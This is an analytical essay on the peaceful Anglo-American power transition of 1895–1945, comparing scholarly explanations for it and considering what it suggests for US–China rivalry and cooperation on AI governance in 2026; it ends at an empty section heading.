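# The Anglo-American Great Rapprochement as a Model for Peaceful Power Shifts in the Age of AI

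## How Britain gave way to the United States, 1895–1945

Historians call the years from about 1895 to 1915, when Britain and the United States settled their quarrels and became friends, the Great Rapprochement. When it began, Britain had the world's largest navy and largest empire, and much of the American public regarded it as a natural enemy. Fifty years later the United States was the leading world power and Britain its junior ally. The two never went to war over the change, and scholars of international relations treat it as the main peaceful case of one leading power giving way to another. Some look to it for lessons about the United States and China. But advanced AI could shift power much faster than steel and battleships did, or place it in the hands of companies.

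### The vocabulary of power shifts

Kori Schake's *A Tale of Two Hegemons* (2017) defines hegemony as the ability to set the rules of international order. A hegemon is strong enough to make the main rules and enforce them. For some theorists, strength is not enough. Ian Clark, whom Schake cites, treats hegemony as special rights and responsibilities that other states confer on a leader. Schake's definition fits this history better because the United States claimed such rights long before other states conferred them. The ruling power is the state that leads at a given time, and the rising power is the state whose growth threatens to displace it.

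Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, holds that major war between a rising power and a ruling power is most likely when the rising power has nearly matched the ruling power in strength and is dissatisfied with the existing order. Near-equality gives it a chance of winning, and dissatisfaction gives it a reason to fight. It follows that a wide gap in strength tends to keep the peace, and that a contented state can overtake the leader without a war.

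Thucydides's Trap is the political scientist Graham Allison's name for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. It refers to the Greek historian who traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen such rivalries since the late fifteenth century, twelve of which ended in war. Allison does not claim that war is inevitable. He argues that the tension can lead to war during the rise, at parity or after one state has passed the other, whereas Organski tied the danger to near-equality. Allison also puts more weight on the ruling power's fears than Organski did, who looked to the challenger's grievances.

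### The quarrels of 1895–1903

The United States had overtaken Britain in output before any of the disputes began. American GDP passed Britain's in the early 1870s, according to the Belfer Center, and by 1916 it had passed that of the entire British Empire. By 1914 the United States was also using about three times as much energy as Britain and making about three times as much iron and steel. The US Navy was still small beside the Royal Navy at the turn of the century, though its tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. In the 1890s, then, the United States had a much larger economy than Britain but a much smaller fleet, so the date of "near-equality" depends on which of the two is compared.

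The first serious test was a dispute between Britain and Venezuela over the land between the Essequibo River, in the colony of British Guiana, and the mouth of the Orinoco to its west. Venezuela asked Washington for help. In July 1895 the US secretary of state, Richard Olney, sent London a note demanding arbitration on the basis of the Monroe Doctrine, the American declaration of 1823 against further European colonization or interference in the Americas. In the note, which became known as *The Olney Corollary*, he declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent" because its resources and isolation made it practically invulnerable to any other power.

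Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused arbitration on those terms and denied that the doctrine bound Britain. President Grover Cleveland then asked Congress to fund an American commission to draw the boundary, and implied that the United States might enforce the result. Fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. According to the Belfer Center, Salisbury warned his finance minister in January 1896 that war with America in the not distant future had become "something more than a possibility". In *Bow to the Hegemon*, an interview with Christopher Nelson, Schake said that war was most likely at this moment in the century of relations she studied. She also called American conduct reckless, given that the US Navy had six ships in the Caribbean.

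Britain gave way on the principle and then bargained over the terms. Salisbury had objected that Venezuela's claim covered two-thirds of the colony and threatened titles that nobody had questioned for generations. In *Mr. Olney to Sir Julian Pauncefote*, an 1896 letter to the British ambassador, Olney conceded that the threat to titles was a weighty objection. He suggested sending all the disputed land to arbitration but counting sixty years' occupation as ownership. The final terms reduced the period to fifty years, which protected more recent holdings, and let political control count as well as settlement. Britain accepted arbitration of the entire boundary with that safeguard.

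The International Court of Justice's *Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2020) recounts that the tribunal gave Venezuela the whole mouth of the Orinoco and gave Britain the land east of it as far as the Essequibo, which was most of the disputed territory. Britain's main concession was to the United States, whose right to intervene it had denied in 1895 but whose terms it signed in 1896. Venezuela lost the land under those terms, which their heading describes as agreed between Britain and the United States. In 1962 Venezuela told the United Nations that the award was "a political transaction carried out behind Venezuela's back". In October 2026, Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* that the Court had heard arguments on the award's validity in May and was deliberating.

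During the Spanish-American War of 1898, Britain was formally neutral but helped the United States by selling coal to its navy and letting its forces use British undersea telegraph cables. The war left the United States with island possessions in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Britain made no attempt to limit them, and gave up little beyond any wish to see American expansion checked. The United States soon reciprocated by refusing to support the Boer republics in their war against Britain in southern Africa from 1899 to 1902.

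The next issue was the canal that the United States wanted to dig across Central America. A treaty of 1850 stood in the way because it provided for a joint British-American canal, as the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Hay-Pauncefote Treaty* explains. The Hay-Pauncefote Treaty of November 1901 cancelled that arrangement. Its text, held in the British foreign ministry's treaty archive as *Treaty Between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1902), gives the United States the exclusive right to regulate and manage the canal. In exchange, merchant ships and warships of all nations observing the treaty's rules were to pass on equal terms and at fair charges. This was valuable to Britain, the largest trading and naval power of the day. But the treaty did not mention fortifications, and the encyclopedia entry *Hay-Pauncefote Treaties (1901)* interprets this omission as allowing the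 United States to fortify the canal. Britain could hardly have counted on its right of passage in a war with the United States.

The last big territorial dispute was over the strip of coast that runs south from Alaska along the edge of Canada. Gold in the Yukon had made the heads of its inlets valuable as ports, and an Anglo-Russian treaty of 1825 was unclear about who owned them. Britain, which still conducted Canada's foreign relations, agreed in January 1903 to put the question to "six impartial jurists of repute", three from each side. President Theodore Roosevelt's three included his secretary of war and a serving senator. The British side consisted of two Canadians and Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England, who voted with the Americans. The United Nations' *The Alaska Boundary Case* (1903) records that the tribunal voted four to two to award the United States an unbroken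 strip around the heads of the inlets.

According to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1903), the line ran about half-way between the rival claims, and Canada gained Wales and Pearse Islands, which the United States had held until then. The two Canadian members still refused to sign, and a wave of anti-British feeling followed, which The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alaska Boundary Dispute* attributes to a sense of betrayal. The British magazine thought Alverstone had judged the case as he saw it. In his written opinion, he reported searching the negotiations of the 1820s and finding no passage in which Britain claimed the heads of the inlets. This gives the magazine's view some support but doesn't rule out other motives. Whatever his reasons, the decision ended a quarrel between Britain and Washington, with most of the losses falling on Canada.

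The historian Anne Orde, whom the Belfer Center quotes, describes the whole sequence to 1903 as "a series of concessions for which the United States made no return". This is fair as an overall judgment but too strong if taken literally, since Britain gained the fifty-year rule, equal treatment in the canal and two islands. These gains were mostly legal protections for particular interests, while Britain gave up any claim to be America's equal in the Western Hemisphere. Scholars call this kind of bargain accommodation, meaning that a state gives up lesser interests to a rising power to protect vital ones.

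### The Admiralty stops planning for war

British naval policy was changing in the same way. Since the 1890s Britain had followed the two-power standard, a commitment to keep as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined. Lord Selborne, the Admiralty's civilian head, told Parliament in 1905 that the standard had never covered cruisers (The Spectator, 1905). If applied strictly, the standard would have obliged Britain to match every American battleship as well as those of its European rivals. The Admiralty quietly left the United States out of the count, which dismayed the War Office, the department that ran the army.

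The Belfer Center reproduces two internal judgments that show the reasoning. In 1901 the First Lord observed that the Americans could easily afford to build a navy as large as Britain's, and then a larger one, if they chose to. "I would never quarrel with the United States if I could possibly avoid it," he wrote. In 1904 the First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, went further. He told his civilian superior that Britain should use every possible means to avoid a war with the United States, because it could not escape "an overwhelming and humiliating defeat". He therefore considered preparing for one a waste of time.

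The head of the world's strongest navy said this about a much smaller one because the Royal Navy could not send its full strength across the Atlantic while rival fleets were growing closer to home, and Britain had no potential ally in the Americas. Britain's naval lead was intact on paper, but before American tonnage had finished tripling, its admirals had stopped counting on that lead in the one theatre where they would have had to fight the United States. By 1914 the Admiralty was measuring itself against Germany and did not regard the US Navy, then the third largest in the world, as a threat.

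### From wartime loans to Bretton Woods

The First World War turned American economic size into leverage over Britain. London had long been the world's banker, and British money had helped to build American railways. But from 1914 Britain bought munitions and supplies in the United States and borrowed there to pay for them. The Belfer Center judges that American loans and supplies, followed by American entry into the war in 1917, were decisive in defeating Germany. In 1916 Congress also approved a naval building programme that put the United States on course for a fleet as large as Britain's.

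By March 1921 British ministers were preparing the public for naval equality with the United States. *Naval Rivalry*, a cable report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, records the First Lord, Lord Lee, telling a dinner of naval architects that the American claim to an equal navy was no cause for friction. Lee said Britain had already adopted a one-power standard, meaning a fleet as strong as any other single fleet. Britain had given up the two-power rule without a fight, but Lee added that it would not have expected to accept such a claim from any nation not of British descent.

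At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain accepted naval parity with the United States by treaty. The two countries, along with Japan, France and Italy, agreed to build no new capital ships (the largest warships) for ten years, to cut their fleets to fixed ratios, and not to fortify their Pacific possessions. The ratio for Britain, the United States and Japan was 5:5:3. According to Schake, the Americans considered parity a favour to Britain because it capped the navies that were challenging British supremacy, while the British thought it unfair to a state with an empire on three oceans. Britain failed to persuade Washington that it needed more ships, and it also had to give up its alliance with Japan, which had helped protect the approaches to India.

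Schake quotes the view that the conference worked because the United States threatened Britain with a ruinous arms race. The threat was probably weaker than it looked from London. President Warren Harding knew that public support for the 1916 programme was flagging, and he traded away ships that Congress might have stopped funding. But Britain could not count on that, and after the war it could not afford an arms race. It still conceded under pressure, to a country that its government now worried about more than it did about Japan.

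Friction continued through the 1920s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, which Britain wanted for guarding its trade routes. A conference at Geneva in 1927 broke up when the two governments could not agree on cruisers, and they did not reach a settlement until the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In the same years the US Army and Navy drew up a plan for a long war against the British Empire, which they expected to fight largely over Canada, and they kept it on file until 1939. The plan was one of a set named after colours, and staff officers draw up plans for wars that nobody intends, but it is still hard to reconcile with a picture of steadily warming friendship after 1903.

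The Second World War completed the shift in power from Britain to the United States that the First had begun. By early 1941 Britain was running out of dollars, and under the Lend-Lease Act of that March the United States supplied it without immediate payment. In July 1944 the Allied governments agreed at Bretton Woods on a monetary system that tied other currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold. Sterling had no comparable role. Britain had helped to draft the rules of the post-war economy but could no longer set them alone. When Lend-Lease ended in 1945, Britain had to ask for a loan. That December the United States agreed to lend it $3.75 billion, on conditions that included making the pound convertible into dollars for current trade within about a year of the loan's approval.

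### When did the handover end?

Historians who agree on these events disagree about when the transition ended, mainly because they are timing different things. The Case File places its Anglo-American case in the early twentieth century and defines the contest as being over global economic dominance and naval supremacy in the Western Hemisphere. By that definition, Britain had conceded the hemisphere by the end of 1903. Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* concentrates on the decade from 1895 to 1905, which is when Schake, talking to Nelson, says the transition actually occurred.

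Schake's own account, *Safe Passage* (2017), covers a far longer period, examining nine episodes that begin with the Monroe Doctrine in 1823. The book's summary carries the series to the unequal "special relationship" of the Second World War, while in the interview Schake dates the last episode to 1923 and the end of the transition to 1945. The two dates are compatible if Britain could no longer lead by 1923 and the United States agreed to lead in 1945. Under the definition of hegemony as rule-setting, 1945 is the better end date, because for much of the time between the wars the United States could set the rules but mostly declined to.

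What "peaceful" can mean here depends on when the transition is said to have ended. If it ended in 1903, it took less than a decade, and arbitrators and diplomats settled nearly everything between the two governments, although Spain lost a war along the way. If it ended in 1945, it included the two most destructive wars in history up to that time. The usual claim that Britain and the United States did not fight each other is still true, since they were on the same side in both. But the wars drained Britain's finances, and Schake notes that America committed itself to enforcing international order only after the second. The American economy had outgrown Britain's long before 1914, so Britain would surely have lost some standing without any fighting, though it is hard to say how much or how soon. The closest thing to a test is the period from 1919 to 1939, when the United States had the means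 to take over but no great war pushed it to do so, and the handover stayed incomplete.

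## Why the handover stayed peaceful

Britain gave way to the United States in 1895, although it could probably have beaten the Americans at sea. In 1914 it went to war with Germany, which had also outgrown it in industry. An explanation of the Anglo-American peace has to account for both decisions. The main candidates are a growing resemblance between the two societies, nearer dangers in Europe, British weakness, and American contentment with the order Britain had built.

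### Resemblance and kinship

Schake's *How International Hegemony Changes Hands*, the lead essay of a 2018 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, attributes the peaceful handover to how the two nations saw themselves. From the 1870s Britain was widening the vote and took pride in doing so peacefully, while the United States was settling the West and starting to think in imperial terms. Britain became a democracy and America an empire at about the same time, so they came to look like each other and unlike everyone else. This similarity left room for compromise in a crisis. Schake argues that by 1895 so many Britons thought of war with America as fratricide that their government was not free to fight one, and that by 1898 Americans had come to feel the same way.

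In a talk to the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, Schake acknowledged that Americans had long defined themselves against Britain, and that the British had looked at American democracy and seen mob rule and corruption. She also said that the United States would certainly have lost a war over Venezuela, in which case fear of defeat cannot explain Britain's retreat. Her best evidence is an open letter in which 350 members of Parliament urged arbitration of any future Anglo-American dispute. But a politician can favour arbitration without any sense of kinship, simply because a war over a South American boundary would be expensive and pointless. The letter also does not show what changed Salisbury's mind.

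The resemblance Schake describes is mainly political, but many people at the time had a cruder, racial kinship in mind. Historians such as Stuart Anderson and Paul Kramer stress the role of Anglo-Saxonism, the belief that the English-speaking peoples were a single race with a special gift for self-government and a right to rule others. This belief flattered the elites of both countries, excluded a large part of the American population, and made it easier for Britons to applaud the American conquests of 1898. Lord Lee was still drawing on it in 1921 when he defended naval equality with the United States. If the kinship was largely racial, the episode is weaker evidence of how democracies treat each other than Schake's version suggests.

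### Nearer threats and lesser interests

Allison replied in Cato Unbound's *The Future of U.S.-China Relations Begins at Home* that shared culture was very important but mattered less than Britain's strategic position and the skill of its diplomats. He thinks Britain would not have put up with so much from Washington if it had not faced Germany and Russia, which were closer and more dangerous. British statesmen separated the interests Britain needed to survive from those it had merely held for a long time or felt strongly about. In the Western Hemisphere, only the protection of Canada was vital, so Britain could give up naval dominance there and its say in Latin American disputes. It was also vital to keep Germany from dominating continental Europe and gaining the coast of the Low Countries, from which an invasion might come, and Britain fought for this in 1914.

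This account is attractive because one rule covers both the concessions and the war. It risks being circular, since it is easy to call an interest vital once a country has fought for it. The Admiralty's judgments of 1901 and 1904 ease that worry, because well before 1914 officials were already treating a quarrel with America as one to avoid, almost whatever Britain had to give up.

Timing is a bigger problem for Allison's argument. Germany passed its first big naval law in 1898, two years after Britain had accepted American terms over Venezuela, so fear of the German fleet can't explain the first concession. Other European worries might explain it. Britain's naval standard in those years was aimed chiefly at France and Russia, and in January 1896, during the Venezuelan crisis, the German emperor publicly congratulated the Boer president on defeating a British-led raid. But the case for nearer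 threats is much stronger for the canal and Alaska settlements than for Venezuela, the crisis Schake's argument fits best.

### Too weak to refuse

Replying to Schake in the same exchange, the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro offered two explanations that don't involve democracy at all, though she said the period was outside her expertise. One resembles Allison's, except that she places the German threat in the 1940s, some forty years after Britain's main concessions. The other, bleaker explanation is that Britain may have conceded simply because it realized it was too weak to win.

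Some of the best support for this comes from Allison's own project at the Belfer Center. It concludes that Britain had "little choice" but to accommodate the United States, and it quotes Salisbury's regret that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could have reduced the United States to a manageable size. "Two such chances are not given to a nation," he wrote. Salisbury was regretting a lost chance for preventive war, meaning a war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later, which suggests little fraternal feeling toward the United States.

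Whether Britain was too weak to fight the United States depends on the year. Schake says America would have lost in 1895, while the First Sea Lord predicted a British humiliation in 1904. They could both be right, in which case weakness explains the later concessions better than the first one, which set the pattern.

Weakness does not explain Britain's earlier restraint either. In his review of Schake's *Safe Passage*, the historian A. W. Purdue notes that Britain settled quarrels over Canada's borders by diplomacy even before the middle of the century, when it had overwhelming military strength. Schake argues that Britain held back in the Civil War because Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, feared that Lincoln's government could stir up dissent in Ireland and Scotland. Yet Britain was willing to threaten force. In 1845, during a dispute over the Oregon territory, it marched soldiers west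 and began assembling a fleet to bombard American ports, and according to Schake, President James Polk backed down. Fifty years later, in the dispute over Venezuela, Britain made no such threat. By then the United States was far stronger, Britain had more rivals, and the two societies had grown more alike, so the contrast is consistent with all three explanations.

### A satisfied challenger

One possible explanation for the peace is that the United States was satisfied with the existing international order. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) reviews a book in which the political scientist Steve Chan argues that the Anglo-American peace contradicts both Thucydides's Trap and power transition theory. Jack Levy, one of the reviewers, disagrees about power transition theory. The theory predicts war only if the rising state is dissatisfied, and Levy finds it plausible that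 the United States accepted the liberal order and "only wanted a bigger piece of the pie". He cites Ronald Tammen and other power transition theorists, who attribute this satisfaction to British leadership, similar institutions, America's distance from European politics and the profitable market it offered British capital. They add that Britain could see that America was satisfied, so it worried less about American growth.

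The weak point of this explanation is that satisfaction is hard to measure. Levy explains that researchers have tried to gauge it by how closely a state's alliances match those of the leading state, or by the state's borrowing costs, but neither measure is generally accepted. The first cannot be used here because the United States had no alliances in the 1890s. Without an independent measure, researchers may infer that the Americans were satisfied from the same peace that their satisfaction is supposed to explain.

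The United States did not always behave like a power satisfied with the British-led order. Allison's list of its actions in the decade after 1897 includes a war with Spain, support for the coup that created Panama, and a claimed right to change governments in the hemisphere. The theory that American satisfaction kept the handover peaceful still holds if these count as regional demands by a state that otherwise left Britain's trading and financial system alone. That seems a fair reading of American policy, but it depends on a judgment about which parts of the order mattered, and someone else could call the same conduct a challenge.

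### From concession to friendship

Charles Kupchan, a political scientist at Georgetown University, tries to show how such explanations could fit together over time. The first chapter of his 2010 book *How Enemies Become Friends* sets out four phases. First, a state facing several threats tries to remove one by making a concession and demanding nothing in return. Next, the rival responds with restraint, and the two begin to trade concessions. Then contacts between officials, businesses and ordinary citizens multiply, and some of the people who benefit lobby for more. Finally, politicians and popular culture begin to portray the old enemy as part of the same community.

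Kupchan devotes a chapter to Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. He argues that strategy matters most at the start of the move from rivalry to peace and identity at the end, which fits both Allison's and Schake's accounts. He thinks a lasting peace requires compatible social orders and a sense of common culture, but not liberal democracy. The Times Higher Education reviewer of his book, *How Enemies Become Friends*, emphasizes that the stronger side must make the opening concession. This puts Kupchan at odds with the bleak reading, because a British concession would have been poor evidence of goodwill if the United States knew that Britain had no choice.

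In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012), the reviewer Stacie Goddard doubts that identity mattered much in this case. Goddard thinks relative decline and threats in several regions led Britain to give up the hemisphere, and that talk of an Anglo-Saxon bond may only have helped win public support for the retreat. Goddard also complains that Kupchan's theory has so many variables that it could fit almost any outcome. Kupchan accepts that the theory is not simple, and says he was trying to solve a problem rather than defend a school of thought.

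His best evidence for culture is Britain's alliance with Japan, which began in 1902 and was over by 1923. He said in World Politics Review's *How Enemies Become Friends* that the British were never as comfortable with the Japanese as with their "Anglo-Saxon brethren". That may well be true, but Britain dropped the alliance as part of the Washington naval settlement, and a government choosing between two friendly countries might have made the same choice without any racial feeling.

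### The same Britain, a different rival

Germany is a better comparison, because Britain faced it in the same years as the United States. According to the Belfer Center, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% in 1860 to 14.8% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. By 1914 Germany was making twice as much steel as Britain. Both Germany and the United States had overtaken Britain in industry, but Britain went to war only with Germany.

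| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Britain | Across the Atlantic, but next to Canada | Across the North Sea |
| Navy | Tonnage nearly tripled, 1900–1910 | Fleet built to rival Britain's near its own coast |
| Regime | Elected president and Congress | Emperor who chose the government, beside an elected parliament |
| Claimed kinship | "Anglo-Saxon", with a shared language | "Teutonic", with related royal families |
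| Outcome | Concessions, then partnership in war | Naval race, then war |

This comparison weakens some explanations. Being overtaken was clearly not enough to make Britain fight. A general British habit of conciliation can't explain the peace, since it failed with Germany. Nor can a general talent for diplomacy. Allison himself contrasts the imagination that British diplomats showed over Venezuela and Alaska with their performance in the month before war broke out in 1914.

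The United States and Germany both expanded their navies, but in different places and for different purposes. Lord Selborne, the same First Lord who in 1901 wished never to quarrel with the Americans, wrote in 1902 that Germany was building its navy "from the point of view of war with us". Unlike the American fleet, the German one would sit within reach of Britain's coast, backed by the strongest army in Europe. This fits a longer pattern described in Levy's review in DiCicco and colleagues. Over five centuries, the great powers have usually combined against a state that threatened to dominate the European continent, but rarely against the leading power in the wider world. A reader of the Case File similarly observed that only one of its wars, between the United States and Japan, was between countries on opposite sides of an ocean.

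Regime type and kinship also fit the outcome, since Germany was less democratic and spoke another language. But the racial language of the time could include Germans too. In 1899 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, publicly proposed an understanding between the "Teutonic race" and the two branches of the Anglo-Saxon one, and the German emperor was Queen Victoria's grandson. Talk of Teutonic cousins faded when relations with Germany soured, which supports Goddard's suspicion that appeals to kinship at least sometimes followed strategic interests.

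Britain's dealings with Russia are even harder to explain by culture. In 1907 Britain settled its main disputes in Asia with tsarist Russia, an autocracy with which hardly any Britons claimed kinship. So Britain didn't need a shared culture or a democratic partner to come to terms with a rival. But democracy and common culture may explain why the American settlement, unlike the Russian one, turned into a lasting friendship.

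Allison's account holds up best in the comparison, but it does not fully explain the peace by itself. He grants that Canada was a vital British interest, and the United States could probably have overrun it. If Washington had demanded Canada, Britain would have had to fight a war it might lose or give up a vital interest. Britain never faced that choice because the United States never made the demand, and this restraint is what power transition theorists mean by satisfaction. The comparison cannot show whether the restraint came from contentment, a sense of kinship or the belief that Canada would eventually join the United States.

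The comparison with Germany has another flaw as a test, because the rivalry between Britain and Germany was only part of the reason they went to war. The Case File partly blames Germany's fear of Russia, whose army was expected to outnumber Germany's by three to one by 1917. Many German leaders favoured a preventive war while they could still win. Without the rivalry with Russia, the naval race might have petered out, and Britain might have accommodated Germany too.

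### Sixteen rivalries and their critics

Collecting more cases, as Allison's project did, is one way around the limits of studying a single pair of states. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the project's staff began with broad histories of the period since 1500 and noted every contest between a major ruling power and a major rising one. They then checked each contest against the leading specialist accounts and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements between historians. The supposed cause of war is a rapid shift in the balance of power between the two states, either in a region or in a field such as sea power. The project counts the outcome as war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in a standard dataset meet the project's criteria.

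Besides the Anglo-American case, the project counts three rivalries that ended without war: Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, the Cold War, and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990. These three are poor precedents for a peaceful change of world leader. Portugal and Spain were dividing up new sea routes and lands, under a pope who could threaten both crowns with excommunication. The Soviet Union never displaced the United States. Schake objects to the German case because Germany, Britain and France all had the same protector. She and Kupchan regard the handover from Britain to the United States as the only peaceful one on record.

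Chan's *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* criticizes this kind of research for selection bias, poor measurement and vagueness about how a power shift leads to war. The project's response to the charge of selection bias is that it included every case it could find. A complete list would avoid that bias, but the Belfer Center has itself published fourteen more candidates, some of them regional rivalries, and it codes seven as wars and seven as peaceful. Adding them all would lower the share of rivalries that ended in war from 75% to 63%. Graduate students and faculty at NYU who repeated the exercise found 21 cases, then set aside three as dynastic or religious contests with little bearing on the present.

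A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a threat to displace the leader. The project acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power and relies on historians' judgment. But historians know which rivals fought, and a rivalry that led to a great war is easier to remember as a struggle for supremacy than one that faded. Power transition theorists at least set a threshold, treating a challenger as an equal once it reaches 80% of the leader's power. The project also acknowledges that sixteen cases are too few to establish a law and says it never meant to propose one, so "twelve out of sixteen" should not be used as odds. Mastro came close to doing so when she cited Allison's work for the claim that such transitions are peaceful 25% of the time.

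Classicists and strategists also object that Allison misreads Thucydides. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017) cites two scholars of Greece, Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, for the view that the History contains no such trap. Oxford Analytica's *IR theorists misrepresent Thucydides* argues more narrowly that Thucydides wanted to explain particular events, not to find general principles. Misenheimer (2019), in *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, denies that the History teaches modern strategists to regard great-power war as inevitable. The project answers that Thucydides was exaggerating when he used the word "inevitable". The quarrel matters little for Britain and the United States, because how well Allison reads Thucydides does not affect whether the pattern is real or the sixteen cases are comparable.

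The Anglo-American case shows that a leading power can lose its place to a rival without fighting it, but not how likely that is to happen again. It also provides unusually good evidence of how the decisions were made, because so many of the participants wrote down their reasons. The Admiralty's internal papers of 1901 and 1904 cite money and the prospect of defeat, while Lee appealed to common descent in an after-dinner speech. This favours Allison's account over Schake's, although an admiral who felt warmly towards Americans would have had little reason to say so in a paper about fleets.

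## Could the United States and China repeat it?

Allison thinks American leaders can learn from Britain without following it into second place. In *Graham Allison*, a 2017 interview for the magazine The Diplomat, Shannon Tiezzi asked him about the historian Arthur Waldron's criticism that accommodating China was likelier to cause a war than to prevent one. Allison replied that accommodation, as Britain practised it towards the United States, is not appeasement, and that he had never called it the way out of the Trap. He wants Washington to consider a range of strategies, from accommodation through a negotiated long peace to undermining the Chinese government. The lesson he takes from Britain, that "wise statesmen distinguish needs from wants," applies to all of them.

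Any government can rank its interests, but Britain's concessions worked because American demands stopped short of Canada, and in 1896 nobody in London could be sure that they would. A concession looks like appeasement rather than accommodation if the other side then demands more, and the government making it has to guess whether that will happen. In Cato Unbound, Allison asked whether war could be avoided if China behaved as the United States did under Theodore Roosevelt, and answered "almost certainly not". Schake, in the same exchange, thought China already resembled the rising United States. Washington had spent decades encouraging China to prosper under the existing rules, much as Britain had encouraged the United States, and China had responded as the Americans once did, by flouting the rules where it could and bullying smaller neighbours.

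### Three meetings in 2026

Xi Jinping now raises the Trap by name when he meets Donald Trump. In Beijing on 14 May 2026, he asked whether the two countries could overcome the Trap and "create a new paradigm of major-country relations", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome," according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). He met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with the Russian president. The introduction to a Chinese-language interview with the scholar Gao Zhikai (2026) quotes Xi as saying there that the Trap is by no means destiny and that the outcome depends on what the major countries choose.

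A rising power has good reason to say such things, whatever it plans to do. The May talks also produced an agreed phrase, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments used it differently. The White House called a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment the "cornerstone" of the deal, while Beijing read the phrase more broadly, as a promise to keep competition within "proper limits". Britain and the United States became friends by signing documents that settled particular quarrels over a boundary, a canal and a strip of coast, whereas the phrase agreed in Beijing settles no such quarrel.

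The two governments have agreed to little on AI beyond talking. China's account of the May summit does not mention AI, though the writer Robert Wright reported in July that the summit had led to a formal dialogue on AI safety, which he understood to be confined to cybersecurity for now. After the September summit, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (Axios, September 2026). Wang still judged in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (2026) that the summit had brought no direct breakthrough on AI.

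The broader principles come from spoken remarks. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control". After the Shenzhen talks, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America noted in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. A spoken principle is easy to drop and gives neither side a way to check on the other.

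### A common danger in place of Germany

If the German threat made Britain more willing to reach agreement with Washington, a shared fear, most obviously of advanced AI, might bring Washington and Beijing together too. Wright makes a version of this argument in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, though he does not mention Britain. He argues that the threats from uncontrolled AI cross borders so easily that national policy alone will not protect any country, and that the United States should therefore start coordinating with China, the other AI superpower.

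His main evidence is a change of mind by Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk. The US government had recently held back two powerful models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, while it assessed their risks. Harris thought the caution was justified, because China would certainly get around the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. But routine delays would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. He concluded that Washington would need either an enforceable treaty or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning action short of open war to disrupt Chinese AI. He found the second option bad enough to say that "a treaty with China is going to have to be on the table".

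One podcast remark is weak evidence of a trend. Still, Harris's argument doesn't depend on trusting or liking China. In that respect it resembles the Admiralty's reasoning in 1901 and 1904, which was based on ship counts.

Wright acknowledges that an AI treaty would not require a full rapprochement. Some hawks point out that the United States signed arms control agreements with the Soviet Union while the two remained enemies. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, also holds that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. They cannot yet agree on AI's most serious risks, let alone on a grand treaty, but a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it is American or Chinese. Wright thinks narrow deals will fall short, so he also wants deep economic, cultural and scientific ties. These would let each country see informally what the other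 is doing, which he calls "organic transparency". Such ties resemble the third of Kupchan's phases, when contacts between the two societies multiply.

The history supports the narrower view. Every quarrel Britain settled with Washington freed some strength for use against Germany. A shared fear of AI gives Washington and Beijing a reason to make agreements about AI, but a concession over Taiwan or the South China Sea would not make an AI model safer. It might create goodwill that helps with an AI treaty, but that link is much weaker than the one between Britain's concessions in the Caribbean and its naval strength in the North Sea.

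The fleet that alarmed the Admiralty was also built by a third country, Germany, whereas American and Chinese companies are building the AI that their own governments fear. Each government sees the other's AI as a danger and its own as a source of strength. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The commission also called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, written between the May and September summits, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between the superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Gao believes that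 peace between the two countries is inevitable but expects China to win the contest in AI, citing its open-source models and an electricity supply two and a half times America's.

The danger comes from the two rivals themselves, which also offers some hope. If part of the danger from AI comes from racing, an agreement to slow down would reduce it directly, whereas Britain and the United States could not have made the German navy smaller by trusting each other more. But the United States and China would each gain by cheating, and even Harris calls verification "very hard".

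### Britain's decline as a warning

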